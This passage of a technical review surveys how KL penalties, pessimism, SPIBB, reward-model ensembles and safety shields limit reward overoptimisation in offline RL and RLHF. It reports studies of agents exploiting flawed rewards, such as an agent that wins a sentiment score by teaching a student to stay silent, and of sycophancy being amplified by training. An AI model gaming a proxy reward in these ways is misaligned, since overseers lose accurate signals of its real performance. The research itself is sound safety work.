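The simpler of Liu's two penalties is √2 × H × [½√(ι/n) + ι/n], where ι is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and the accepted probability of failure. When the count n is large, this penalty is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The other penalty also uses the observed variance, so it is smaller for actions whose outcomes vary little.

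Step 3 makes earlier decisions more cautious too. Suppose an action leads to the state in the three-action example, with β = 0.1. The true soft value of that state is 0.56. With the KL penalty alone, C inflates the estimate to 0.66, and subtracting 1/√count lowers it to 0.41.

The method also falls back on the baseline more literally than ordinary pessimism does. In a state with no records, every action has Q = 0, so the tilt leaves the reference probabilities unchanged. Much the same happens when there are too few records. In the example, with Liu's simpler penalty, a 5% chance of failure and 100 records, the values of all three actions drop to 0 and the learner keeps the baseline, whereas pure pessimism with a large penalty switches to A.

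Liu proves that on some problems every method needs at least on the order of

|X| × |A| × C × H³ / (ε × max[ε, β])

records to come within a small ε of the regularised optimum, where C is the concentrability. For data collected at states and actions chosen in advance, pessimistic soft value iteration matches this, up to logarithms, when β is at least 1.4H. That is a very strong KL penalty. At γ = 0.95 it means β ≥ 28, although no policy can earn more than 20, and the best policy then changes each action's probability by at most a factor of about 2. At lower temperatures the general guarantee has H⁴ in place of H³. Liu also notes that at the sample sizes in the paper's simulations, the bounds are larger than the loss from simply returning the reference policy.

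Data from the reference policy can also contain very few examples of events that are more likely under the regularised optimum. The exp(1/β) cap on probability ratios holds for a single decision, but not for whole sequences of events when outcomes are random and there are many steps. Liu proves a weaker limit: if the regularised optimum produces an event with probability p, the reference produces it with probability at least exp(−2.75H/β) × p^(1 + 6H/β). At β = 6H, an event that happens 1% of the time under the optimum might happen as rarely as 0.006% of the time in the data. Text generation largely avoids this problem because the chosen token fully determines the next state.

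### Where the plug-in learner fails

Liu's counterexample shows what can go wrong without the uncertainty penalty. The learner makes one decision, which leads either to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to a bad state that gives none. Half the time, the reference policy takes a main action that leads to the good state with probability 3/4. The rest of the time, it takes one of many rare actions, each of which leads to the good state with probability 1/2.

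There are about as many rare actions as recorded decisions, so each rare action has half a record on average. Roughly 15% of them have exactly one record, which is a success. The plug-in learner estimates that these actions always work and, at a low temperature, gives them at least half the probability. Its expected loss is at least 0.09γH regardless of dataset size. At γ = 0.95, that is 1.7 out of a possible 20, provided β is below a threshold of about 0.5 or less, depending on the amount of data. On the same problems, the loss of pessimistic soft value iteration shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

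In Liu's example, the number of rare actions grows with the dataset, so more data is never enough to estimate them all well, though it eventually would be on a problem of fixed size. Language models seem closer to Liu's example, since they have far more possible responses than any dataset has records. But a reward model estimates similar responses together, so its errors are not independent as the example assumes.

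The failure occurs only at a low temperature, because a strong KL penalty would keep the rare actions rare. In a simulation on a different family of problems with β = 8H, the plug-in learner lost less than either version of the pessimistic method. It is an open question whether pessimism is ever necessary at such high temperatures.

### Disagreement between reward models

All of these penalties need counts, but almost every long response that a language model writes is new, so its count is zero. Developers most often use disagreement between reward models instead. They train several reward models on the same comparisons and trust a score less when the models differ.

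In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, using a different random seed each time. They then fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

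They then combined five reward models at a time. In a task of summarising Reddit posts with best-of-n, the winning summaries beat those of the starting model in this share of cases, according to a larger reward model:

- single reward model: 85.3%
- five with the same pretraining, averaged: 87.3%
- five with different pretraining, averaged: 90%

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles with different pretraining also reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence, so they improved on the KL penalty alone. But most of the benefit came from averaging the scores. Subtracting the standard deviation, which is the uncertainty penalty, usually did no better than the mean alone, and taking the lowest score did worse overall.

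Some errors survived because every model in the ensemble shared them. After training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

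In the three-action example, this failure is complete. Suppose we build an ensemble by resampling the 100 records and averaging each action's rewards. Both records of C are successes, so every resample that contains C gives it an average of exactly 1.00. Because these estimates are identical, the penalty for C is zero, even though C has the least data and therefore the largest 1/√count.

### How much to subtract

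Researchers have combined ensemble scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the single estimated reward r with a distribution of plausible rewards, and let an imaginary adversary choose a worse distribution at a price of β times its KL divergence from the original. The resulting reward is

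−β × log(average of exp(−r/β)).

When β is very large, this is the mean of the plausible rewards, and as β approaches zero it becomes their minimum. If the plausible rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, so weakening the KL penalty makes the learner more pessimistic. They acknowledge that the two coefficients could differ.

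The normal approximation can be very inaccurate at low temperatures. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the approximation gives 0.71. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16 and the approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles. With five members, its typical error is 71% of the true variance.

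Their derivation also reveals a problem with the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. When the reward is uncertain, that reading gives an estimate of β × log(average of exp(r/β)), which is higher than the mean. With a uniform prior, C's mean estimate is 0.75, as before. At β = 0.1, the Bayesian formula raises it to 0.86, while the adversarial one lowers it to 0.51. The Bayesian argument for the KL penalty therefore supports optimism about uncertain rewards, so pessimism has to be justified by the desire for protection against errors.

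The paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments on language models. It also requires a distribution of plausible rewards that matches the reward model's actual errors, and an ordinary reward model does not provide one.

### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use ordinary comparisons to train a single reward model that outputs both a mean and a standard deviation for each response. A larger standard deviation reduces the training loss when the model ranks a pair wrongly and increases it when the model ranks the pair correctly.

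The penalty is based on how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, rather than directly on the standard deviation. Each overlap is scored from 0 to 1, and the penalty subtracted is 10 times the average. Under this method, a response counts as uncertain if its reward could easily be confused with others.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters using PPO and compared its answers with GPT-4o's, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The untrained model won 14.6% of the time. Every method improved at first, and these were the peaks:

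| Reward model | Training step at the peak | Win rate at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, mean minus variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 256 steps but raised it little, if at all. The probabilistic model both delayed and raised the peak, but performance still declined afterward. The comparison also favors the methods in one respect, because it uses each method's best step, which the judge had to identify. With a penalty weight of 0, the method behaved much like the standard one, and with a weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

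Measuring uncertainty by overlap can reduce the penalty on a response whose estimated reward is implausibly high, although the optimizer's curse is a reason to increase it. Suppose typical responses have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives them an overlap of 1 with each other. A response with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of only 0.14, so its penalty is much smaller. Even with a standard deviation of 4, its overlap would be only 0.54, and it would still be penalized less than a typical response. In Sun and colleagues' tests, however, the measure did rise on unfamiliar material, such as mathematics, legal questions and Chinese text, while the two ensemble methods gave similar uncertainty everywhere.

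### Penalising text that the reward data never contained

Another approach is to model the data used to train the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in that data. If this output gives a token zero probability, the token is "unsupported", and the learner assigns it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. This applies the idea of R-MIN to single tokens.

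The method measures familiarity against the reward model's training data instead of the reference model, and the two often differ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* notes that reward models are usually trained on responses from earlier or mixed policies, so its version of the chi-squared bound measures distance from that data. The bound also includes any change in the prompts.

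To check whether support matters, Dai and colleagues collected responses from throughout training and compared each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with only supported tokens, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported tokens, not far above chance. Part of this gap may arise because unsupported responses are more common later in training, when longer optimization against the proxy has also favored responses that it wrongly scores highly.

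They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters against proxy reward models of three sizes. With their method, the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward at every size. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including PPO with and without a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. When they varied the strength of the KL penalty, the runs with that penalty began to overoptimise closer to the starting model, while the new method moved further from it without a decline in gold reward. This is the most direct evidence that a penalty tied to the data can beat a KL penalty, though the results were again scored by a gold model rather than by people.

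The method doesn't correct several kinds of error. C appears twice in the three-action data, so it is supported and receives no penalty. A neural network also never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cutoff for what counts as supported, much like SPIBB's threshold. Every token in a response can be supported even if the response as a whole is unlike anything in the data. Dai and colleagues also note that if the prompt is unfamiliar, the reward model may not be able to judge any response reliably.

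### Counting similar responses

The measure most similar to a count uses the reward model's internal features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the score. Hahami and colleagues recommend applying a Bayesian estimate to that last layer alone. In its simplest form, the variance for a response with features φ is proportional to φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where the matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all the training records. If each feature simply marked one action, this would equal 1/count, and its square root would be the familiar 1/√count. With real features, records of similar responses count partially, as with SPIBB's pseudo-counts. The calculation needs only one run of the reward model and one multiplication by a matrix, so it takes far less compute than an ensemble.

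How well a data-dependent penalty works depends on the features used to compute it. If the features capture whether an answer is a tidy list but not whether its items are correct, thousands of records of good lists will make a useless list seem well covered by the data, so its penalty will be small. The estimated reward comes from the same features, so the useless list will also get a high score.

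## Which flaws of the baseline survive training?

A policy that falls back on a baseline also takes on the baseline's mistakes. Whether a mistake survives training depends on the method, how often the baseline makes it, and whether it lowers the reward.

### A rare mistake with evidence against it

In the three-action example, C is a mistake that the baseline makes 2% of the time. It looked like the best action only because both of its trials gave a reward of 1. Suppose that both had given 0 instead, so that the data are now weak but correct evidence against C. The methods then treat C as follows:

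| Method | Probability of C after two failures | After two successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| SPIBB variant that may cut rare actions | 0 | 0.02 |
| Pessimism, c = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.00006 | 0.58 |

Standard SPIBB has to keep the probability of C at 0.02 until the data contain ten records of it, because its copying rule depends only on the count. The baseline takes C once in fifty decisions, so collecting ten records takes about 500 decisions. For a mistake that the baseline makes once in a million decisions, it would take about ten million. SPIBB therefore corrects frequent mistakes early and rare ones late, if at all, and it also keeps the baseline's mistakes in states the baseline seldom reaches. This does little harm if the mistake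 is mild, as here, where it reduces the average reward by about 0.01, but it can do serious harm if the rare action is a dangerous drug dose.

Training with the KL penalty makes C rarer but never removes it. C's estimated reward is now 0.50 below A's, so training divides C's probability relative to A's by exp(0.5/β). Making C a hundred times rarer relative to A requires a β of about 0.11 or less. But at β = 0.1, two lucky trials would have raised C's probability to 58%. So when β is low enough to nearly eliminate a bad action on little evidence, a few lucky results can also make an action more likely.

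Pessimism removes C in both cases, but it can make a common fault worse. With a strong penalty, the policy always takes A, the action with the most data. If A has a side effect that the reward omits, the share of patients who suffer it rises from 80% to 100%.

### When the baseline is wrong almost everywhere

Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the baseline in randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, each leading to one of four possible next states. The only reward was 1 for entering a goal state, which they placed where it was hardest to reach. They set the baseline's value to η × (value of the best policy) + (1 − η) × (value of acting at random), with η ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

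SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets at η = 0.1, where the baseline acts almost at random and so spreads its data thinly over all the actions. If it visits a state 36 times, each of the four actions has about nine records. That is below the experiment's threshold of 10, so SPIBB copies the baseline completely in that state, mistakes included, although 36 records may well be enough to tell a good action from a bad one. On larger datasets the counts pass the threshold, and SPIBB caught up with the other methods.

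At η = 0.9, only the SPIBB algorithms counted as safe, and that standard allowed some loss relative to the baseline in the worst 1% of runs. The paper scores each policy on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the best policy is 1, and describes −0.5 as still a good result in this setting. The gap between the baseline and the best policy is only a tenth of the distance from random behaviour to the best policy, so a score of −0.5 is a loss of a twentieth of that distance.

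The variant allowed to cut rare actions was safe at all nine levels of baseline quality and every dataset size, with a slight exception at η = 0.9 when the threshold was very low. The pessimistic method RaMDP was unsafe across much of the range, especially with good baselines or small datasets. Copying the baseline therefore helps when the baseline is good, and someone has to judge whether it is before training starts.

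### The equal-reward rule

Under a KL penalty, what matters most is whether the reward registers the fault. Take two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt. The KL solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides both by the same Z, so

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

If the two estimated rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the two responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives a wrong date three times as often as the right one, and the reward model scores both answers the same, the trained model will also give the wrong date three times as often, whatever β is. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same solution and describes it as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. The rule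 holds exactly only for the ideal solution, which real training approximates.

The same is true with a chi-squared penalty. Both penalties average a function of the probability ratio over the reference model's responses. Under any smooth penalty of this kind, the best ratio for a response depends only on its reward, so the best policy scales the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

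*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the trained model's choices with the reward model's learned preferences. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ 60% of the time, and β = 1. If the reference model writes the two equally often, the trained model writes y₁ 60% of the time, matching the preference. If the reference model writes y₁ only 20% of the time, the trained model writes it 27% of the time. According to the paper, this bias comes from having any reference model in the objective, so switching to another divergence cannot remove it.

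A KL penalty treats faults that the reward doesn't register more predictably than SPIBB or pessimism, since it leaves them at the rate they had in the baseline. SPIBB and pessimism give all the available probability to the action with the highest score, so when two well-tested actions earn equal reward, sampling noise determines which one is chosen. The fault may then disappear or become the standard behaviour.

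### When training makes a fault more common

Most faults are properties that many responses share, such as flattery or excessive length, and these responses rarely all have the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how the rate of such a fault changes. If a share p of the reference model's responses have the fault, then under the KL solution

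new rate − p = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's faulty responses and m₀ is the same average over the others. If the two averages are equal, the fault keeps its old rate.

Suppose 10% of responses have the fault and β = 0.1. The rate rises to 23% if faulty responses all score 0.1 higher than the others, and falls to 4% if they all score 0.1 lower. The rate can change even when average rewards are equal, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. For example, if half the faulty responses score 0.7 and half score 0.3, while all the others score 0.5, the rate rises to 29%.

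Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. If the people who compare responses favour agreement, the reward model learns to favour it too, and training then makes the language model agree more. In their experiments, this bias in the reward was common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration. As a remedy, they derive a penalty on agreement that produces the policy closest to the ordinary KL solution among those no more sycophantic than the reference model. This only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if the reference model endorses false beliefs 30% of the time, the trained model may do so just as often.

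*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raised the same concern about social bias. Training usually starts from the pretrained model and also uses it as the reference for the KL penalty, so biases the model picked up from internet text, such as those about demographic groups, can persist. The paper also describes how a harmless-looking correlation can become a flaw, since the reward model may learn to reward confidence itself if the pretrained model tends to sound confident when it is right.

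### Removing the annotators' bias but not the reference's

Any bias in a trained model could come from the reference model or from the people who compared the responses. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, separated the two with an artificial dataset. They ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators with built-in preferences for certain names then compared the responses. The reference models used each kind of name about equally often, so a strong preference after training had to come from the annotators.

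Their method extends DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons. It adds one number for each annotator, which measures how much that annotator favours responses with a stated attribute, and fits these numbers together with the model. A vote that the annotator's bias can explain then has less influence on the model. When both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the bias terms cancel and the vote counts as usual. A simpler version uses one number for all annotators, and gave these shares of signatures:

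| Model and attribute | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B, woman-coded names | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 0.5B, black-coded names | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.608 |
| Llama 8B, woman-coded names | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 |
| Llama 8B, black-coded names | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 |

DPO absorbed the annotators' bias almost completely, even though its objective includes a KL penalty. This is possible because a socially important change can be very small when measured by KL divergence. Raising the share of one kind of name from 50% to 96%, for example, requires only about 0.54 nats for the whole response, however long it is.

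BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. With real annotators who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. There was no known correct length, so it is unclear how much of the remaining extra length was bias.

It is impossible to tell from the votes how biased the annotators are as a group. If every annotator favours woman-coded names by the same amount, their votes look exactly as they would if those names really made a response better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the data determine how the annotators' biases differ but not the level of bias they share, so someone has to choose that level. By default, training starts from the reference model and leaves woman-coded names at the reference model's rate, which preserves any bias already in that rate.

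The alternative is to set a target rate. Suppose the reference model uses woman-coded names 70% of the time and the target is 50%. The odds must then fall from 7:3 to 1:1. At β = 0.1, this means lowering the reward of those responses by 0.085. Ferrara and colleagues used this adjustment to bring a biased DPO model to equal rates.

The reference models in the main experiment were nearly balanced, so the experiment only shows a model returning to a fair reference. The equal-reward rule implies mathematically that a model would also inherit the bias of an unfair reference, but the experiment did not measure this. The method also corrects only the attributes that the user names. When Ferrara and colleagues named just one of two biased attributes, the bias in the other remained.

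### When the baseline itself is a guess

A hand-built controller specifies an action in every state, including states that nobody has recorded. A treatment protocol that forbids a drug for patients with kidney failure applies whether or not the dataset contains such a patient. A baseline imitated from data has no such rule and is least reliable in the states with the fewest records, which are also the states where SPIBB copies it.

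Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from how often each action appears in each state. When a state never appears in the data, they give every action the same probability. With four possible drugs, the patient with kidney failure would then receive the forbidden one a quarter of the time.

A rare action in a well-known state is a much smaller problem than a state with few records. In the three-action example, the estimate of C's probability is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.014, which is imprecise but still shows that the baseline seldom takes C. In a state with two records, the estimated probability of any action can only be 0, ½ or 1.

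Their safety theorem pays for this uncertainty with a wider margin. The policy may fall below the true baseline by SPIBB's usual ζ plus

[2R_max / (1 − γ)] × √([3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)] / 2N),

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step, N is the number of recorded trajectories, and the accepted probability of failure rises by 2δ′. With 50 states, four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, bringing the extra term down to 0.1 takes about 49 million trajectories. Longer trajectories do not reduce it, because the steps within one trajectory depend on each other.

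No choice of threshold removes this term either. Simão and colleagues explain that it is needed because otherwise someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that the best possible policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of doing as well as that policy.

In practice the loss depends on the task. On random problems like those of Laroche and colleagues, SPIBB had a slightly *higher* average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. On small datasets, though, its bad runs were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline, which were clearly worse than the true baseline's. On the helicopter task, where no state repeats exactly, the loss was larger. The true baseline scored 2.27. One estimate came from a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions, and the other from pseudo-counts:

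| Recorded steps | Baseline given to SPIBB | Score of that baseline | Average score with SPIBB | Runs that beat the true baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | true | 2.27 | 2.85 | 93% |
| 3,000 | neural network | 1.47 | 2.29 | 58% |
| 3,000 | pseudo-counts | 1.22 | 2.23 | 51% |
| 10,000 | true | 2.27 | 3.34 | 99% |
| 10,000 | neural network | 1.88 | 2.97 | 97% |
| 10,000 | pseudo-counts | 1.26 | 2.75 | 93% |

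Both imitations flew considerably worse than the policy they imitated. With 10,000 steps of data, SPIBB could make up for this. With 3,000 steps, most of SPIBB's improvement went into making up for the imitation's flaws, and it ended up at about the level of the true baseline. Soft-SPIBB, which limits the total change in each state instead of copying rare actions, was less sensitive to these flaws. With pseudo-counts and 3,000 steps, it averaged 2.66 and beat the true baseline in 79% of runs. Even a poor imitation was far better than no baseline, since plain deep Q-learning averaged −0.77.

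A learned baseline can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies reference policies that learn from an expert's recorded actions and then become almost certain of a single action. The KL penalty for departing from such a policy becomes very large, which makes training unstable and reduces performance. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. If the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the penalty for the same distance becomes 10,000 times larger.

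### Staying close to an imitator

The opposite problem arises when an imitator is rightly uncertain and so assigns some probability to actions that the trusted people it learned from would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit this when it maximises reward while staying within a certain KL divergence of the imitator.

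An agent can diverge greatly from the trusted people even if both the agent and the people are close to the imitator. Suppose the people never take some action X, while the imitator and the agent each take it 0.5% of the time. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes X and the people never do. Training an imitator reduces only the people's divergence from the imitator, which is little evidence of how an agent close to the imitator compares with the people.

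The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened before and is simple to describe.
2. For every explanation of the people's behaviour, there is another that agrees with it on everything so far, but predicts that the people will pursue the agent's reward once the event happens.
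3. The second explanation needs a slightly longer program. If it needs Δ extra bits, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. The two explanations have made the same predictions so far, so no past data can change their relative weights.
5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its predictions to reward-seeking behaviour. The agent can switch to that behaviour for a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

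If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the reward-seeking behaviour a share of about one in a million, and the agent would use 14 nats to switch to it. This is a total, so the agent could then pursue reward indefinitely without using any more. Δ depends on how complicated the reward and the event are to describe, and on one further number needed for the search, but not directly on how well the people behave.

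More training data helps very little. It can only raise the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They see the weakness in using an imitator as the reference, rather than in KL itself, because an imitator never gives any action exactly zero probability. If the reference does give an action zero probability, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it does too. Total variation distance, another common measure, lacks this property. With a limit on that distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the estimated reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

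### The silent teacher

The idealised imitator cannot be built, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, both as the reference and to play a student in a conversation. The agent played the teacher, and its reward was a small sentiment model's score of how positive the student's replies were. They strictly limited the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation to either 10 or 20 nats, instead of using a penalty.

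The agent learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the sentiment model gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its KL allowance in the first few turns to establish this pattern. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also changed the line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time.

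Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons, and to those of the 20-nat agent in 89%. An agent that diverges from the reference by 10 nats can always do something the reference does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly answer with silence even that often. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them.

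The experiment also shows why the average KL per token can mislead. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total KL the same lowered the average, but silence was at least as frequent. A single switch that uses 10 nats averages 0.04 per token over 256 tokens and 0.01 over 1,024.

This supports part of the argument, because the agent found a simple behaviour that people would rarely show and that the reference model had not ruled out. But the theorem also relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, and the outcome was poor but harmless. The reference was also a purely predictive model, whereas many developers use one they have already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

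### An imitator that asks for help

They propose being pessimistic about the imitation itself, using a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps every explanation of the people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do instead of acting.

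Suppose there are two plausible explanations. One gives actions A, B and X the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, never takes X, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary imitator would average the two explanations and sometimes take X.

If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates do. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the people. The probability that the imitator asks for help also approaches zero over time, fast enough that the sum of its cube over all time is finite.

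Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues mention using an ensemble of models as the set of plausible explanations, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble may leave out an important possibility. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness, as the previous section described. The remedy also protects only against errors of imitation, so if the trusted people themselves do something harmful, the agent may do it too.

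### Requiring safety separately

One response to all these problems is to stop relying on the baseline to guarantee safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, keeps SPIBB for improving the reward and adds a separate filter, called a shield, that blocks dangerous actions. The user specifies the unsafe states, the target states, and which transitions are possible. The probabilities of those transitions come from the data.

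1. For each possible transition, compute a range that should contain its true probability. The range extends √[log(2/δ_T) / 2n] to each side of the estimate, where n is the action's count and δ_T is the accepted chance that this range is wrong.
2. For each action, find the probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, assuming the worst probabilities within the ranges and the safest possible choices afterwards.
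3. Block the action unless this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the allowed ones.
5. Run SPIBB with this corrected baseline, keeping the blocked actions at zero.

This would stop SPIBB from copying a dangerous C. Suppose that A, B and C are drugs that might each injure a patient, that no injury appears in the 100 records, and that θ is 0.2. If the ranges are centred on the observed frequencies and hold jointly with 90% confidence, the highest plausible injury rates are 17% for A, 36% for B and 100% for C. The shield blocks C, but it also blocks B, which would need 60 records without an injury to be allowed. That leaves only A, whose average reward of 0.50 is lower than the original baseline's 0.526. This drop does not violate SPIBB's guarantee, which now applies to the corrected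 baseline.

If at least one action in every state passes the test, then with high probability each allowed action meets the safety requirement. But this guarantee covers each decision separately and does not include the risk from earlier decisions. Suppose a policy repeatedly chooses an action with a 10% chance of leading to an unsafe state, although a completely safe route is available after each step. Each choice passes at θ = 0.2, but after seven of them the chance of having entered an unsafe state is 52%.

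The paper reports 1,000 runs for each method and dataset size on four benchmarks: random problems with traps, the Wet Chicken river, a slippery frozen lake with holes, and a small Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. The methods were SPIBB and the pessimistic method DUIPI, each with and without a shield. Every run used a baseline estimated from the data, so the shield also had to correct for uniform guesses in unvisited states.

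The shielded methods generally did better with small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the difference mostly disappeared with large ones. The largest gain was in Pac-Man, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On the frozen lake, neither kind of policy reached the goal when trained on little data, but only the shielded ones stayed out of the holes. On the random problems, the shielded methods started with slightly negative average scores, so some policies still ended up in traps.

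Part of the advantage comes from extra information, since the unshielded methods had no list of unsafe states and no map. The formal guarantee probably contributed little on the smallest datasets. With ten records of an action, the ranges in the random problems extend about 0.7 in each direction, so the data can hardly show that any risky action is safe. If no action in a state passes the test, the practical algorithm allows the least dangerous one and others close to it, and the theorem no longer applies.

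More data can make the corrected baseline worse. As the ranges narrow, more actions pass the fixed limit θ, including moderately risky ones that the shield used to block. On some of the benchmarks, the corrected baseline's score fell as the dataset grew.

Shielding also requires someone to know the danger beforehand and describe it as a set of states. That is practical for a waterfall or holes in a lake. It is much harder for a language model, because the same sentence may be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another, and nobody has a list of the falsehoods the reference model has learned.

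## Can training reach good behaviour that the baseline rarely shows?

A baseline can also fail by almost never taking the right action, and a learner that defers to it will rarely take that action either. Suppose C's true reward in the three-action example is 0.95 instead of 0.20. The 100 records are the same, including C's two successes, but C's high estimate is now nearly correct.

| Method | True value if C is worth 0.20 | True value if C is worth 0.95 |
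| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.526 | 0.541 |
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0.670 | 0.685 |
| Pessimism, c = 1 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.372 | 0.809 |
| Plain learner | 0.200 | 0.950 |

SPIBB still takes C only 2% of the time, so C's count will take about 400 more trials to reach 10. The pessimistic learner would switch to C after about 200 more trials if the baseline kept collecting the data and C's average stayed near 0.95. If its own policy collects the data instead, it always chooses B, and C's count stays at 2.

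### Response coverage

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues measure how hard it is to find the best behaviour by sampling from a model. Their measure, response coverage, is the average over prompts of

1 / (the model's probability of giving an optimal response).

For a single prompt, response coverage is the average number of responses the model has to write to get an optimal one, so lower is better. In the example with C as the best action, the baseline's response coverage is 1/0.02 = 50. One hard prompt can dominate the average across prompts. If a model finds the best response half the time on 99 prompts and one time in a million on the hundredth, its response coverage is about 10,000.

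Response coverage determines how well best-of-N sampling works. If the scores are accurate, best-of-N misses the optimal responses only when none of the N samples is optimal. Averaged over prompts, the probability of this is at most the response coverage divided by N. With a coverage of 50, 1,000 samples are enough to keep the failure rate to at most 5%, though 149 are enough in the example because it has only one prompt.

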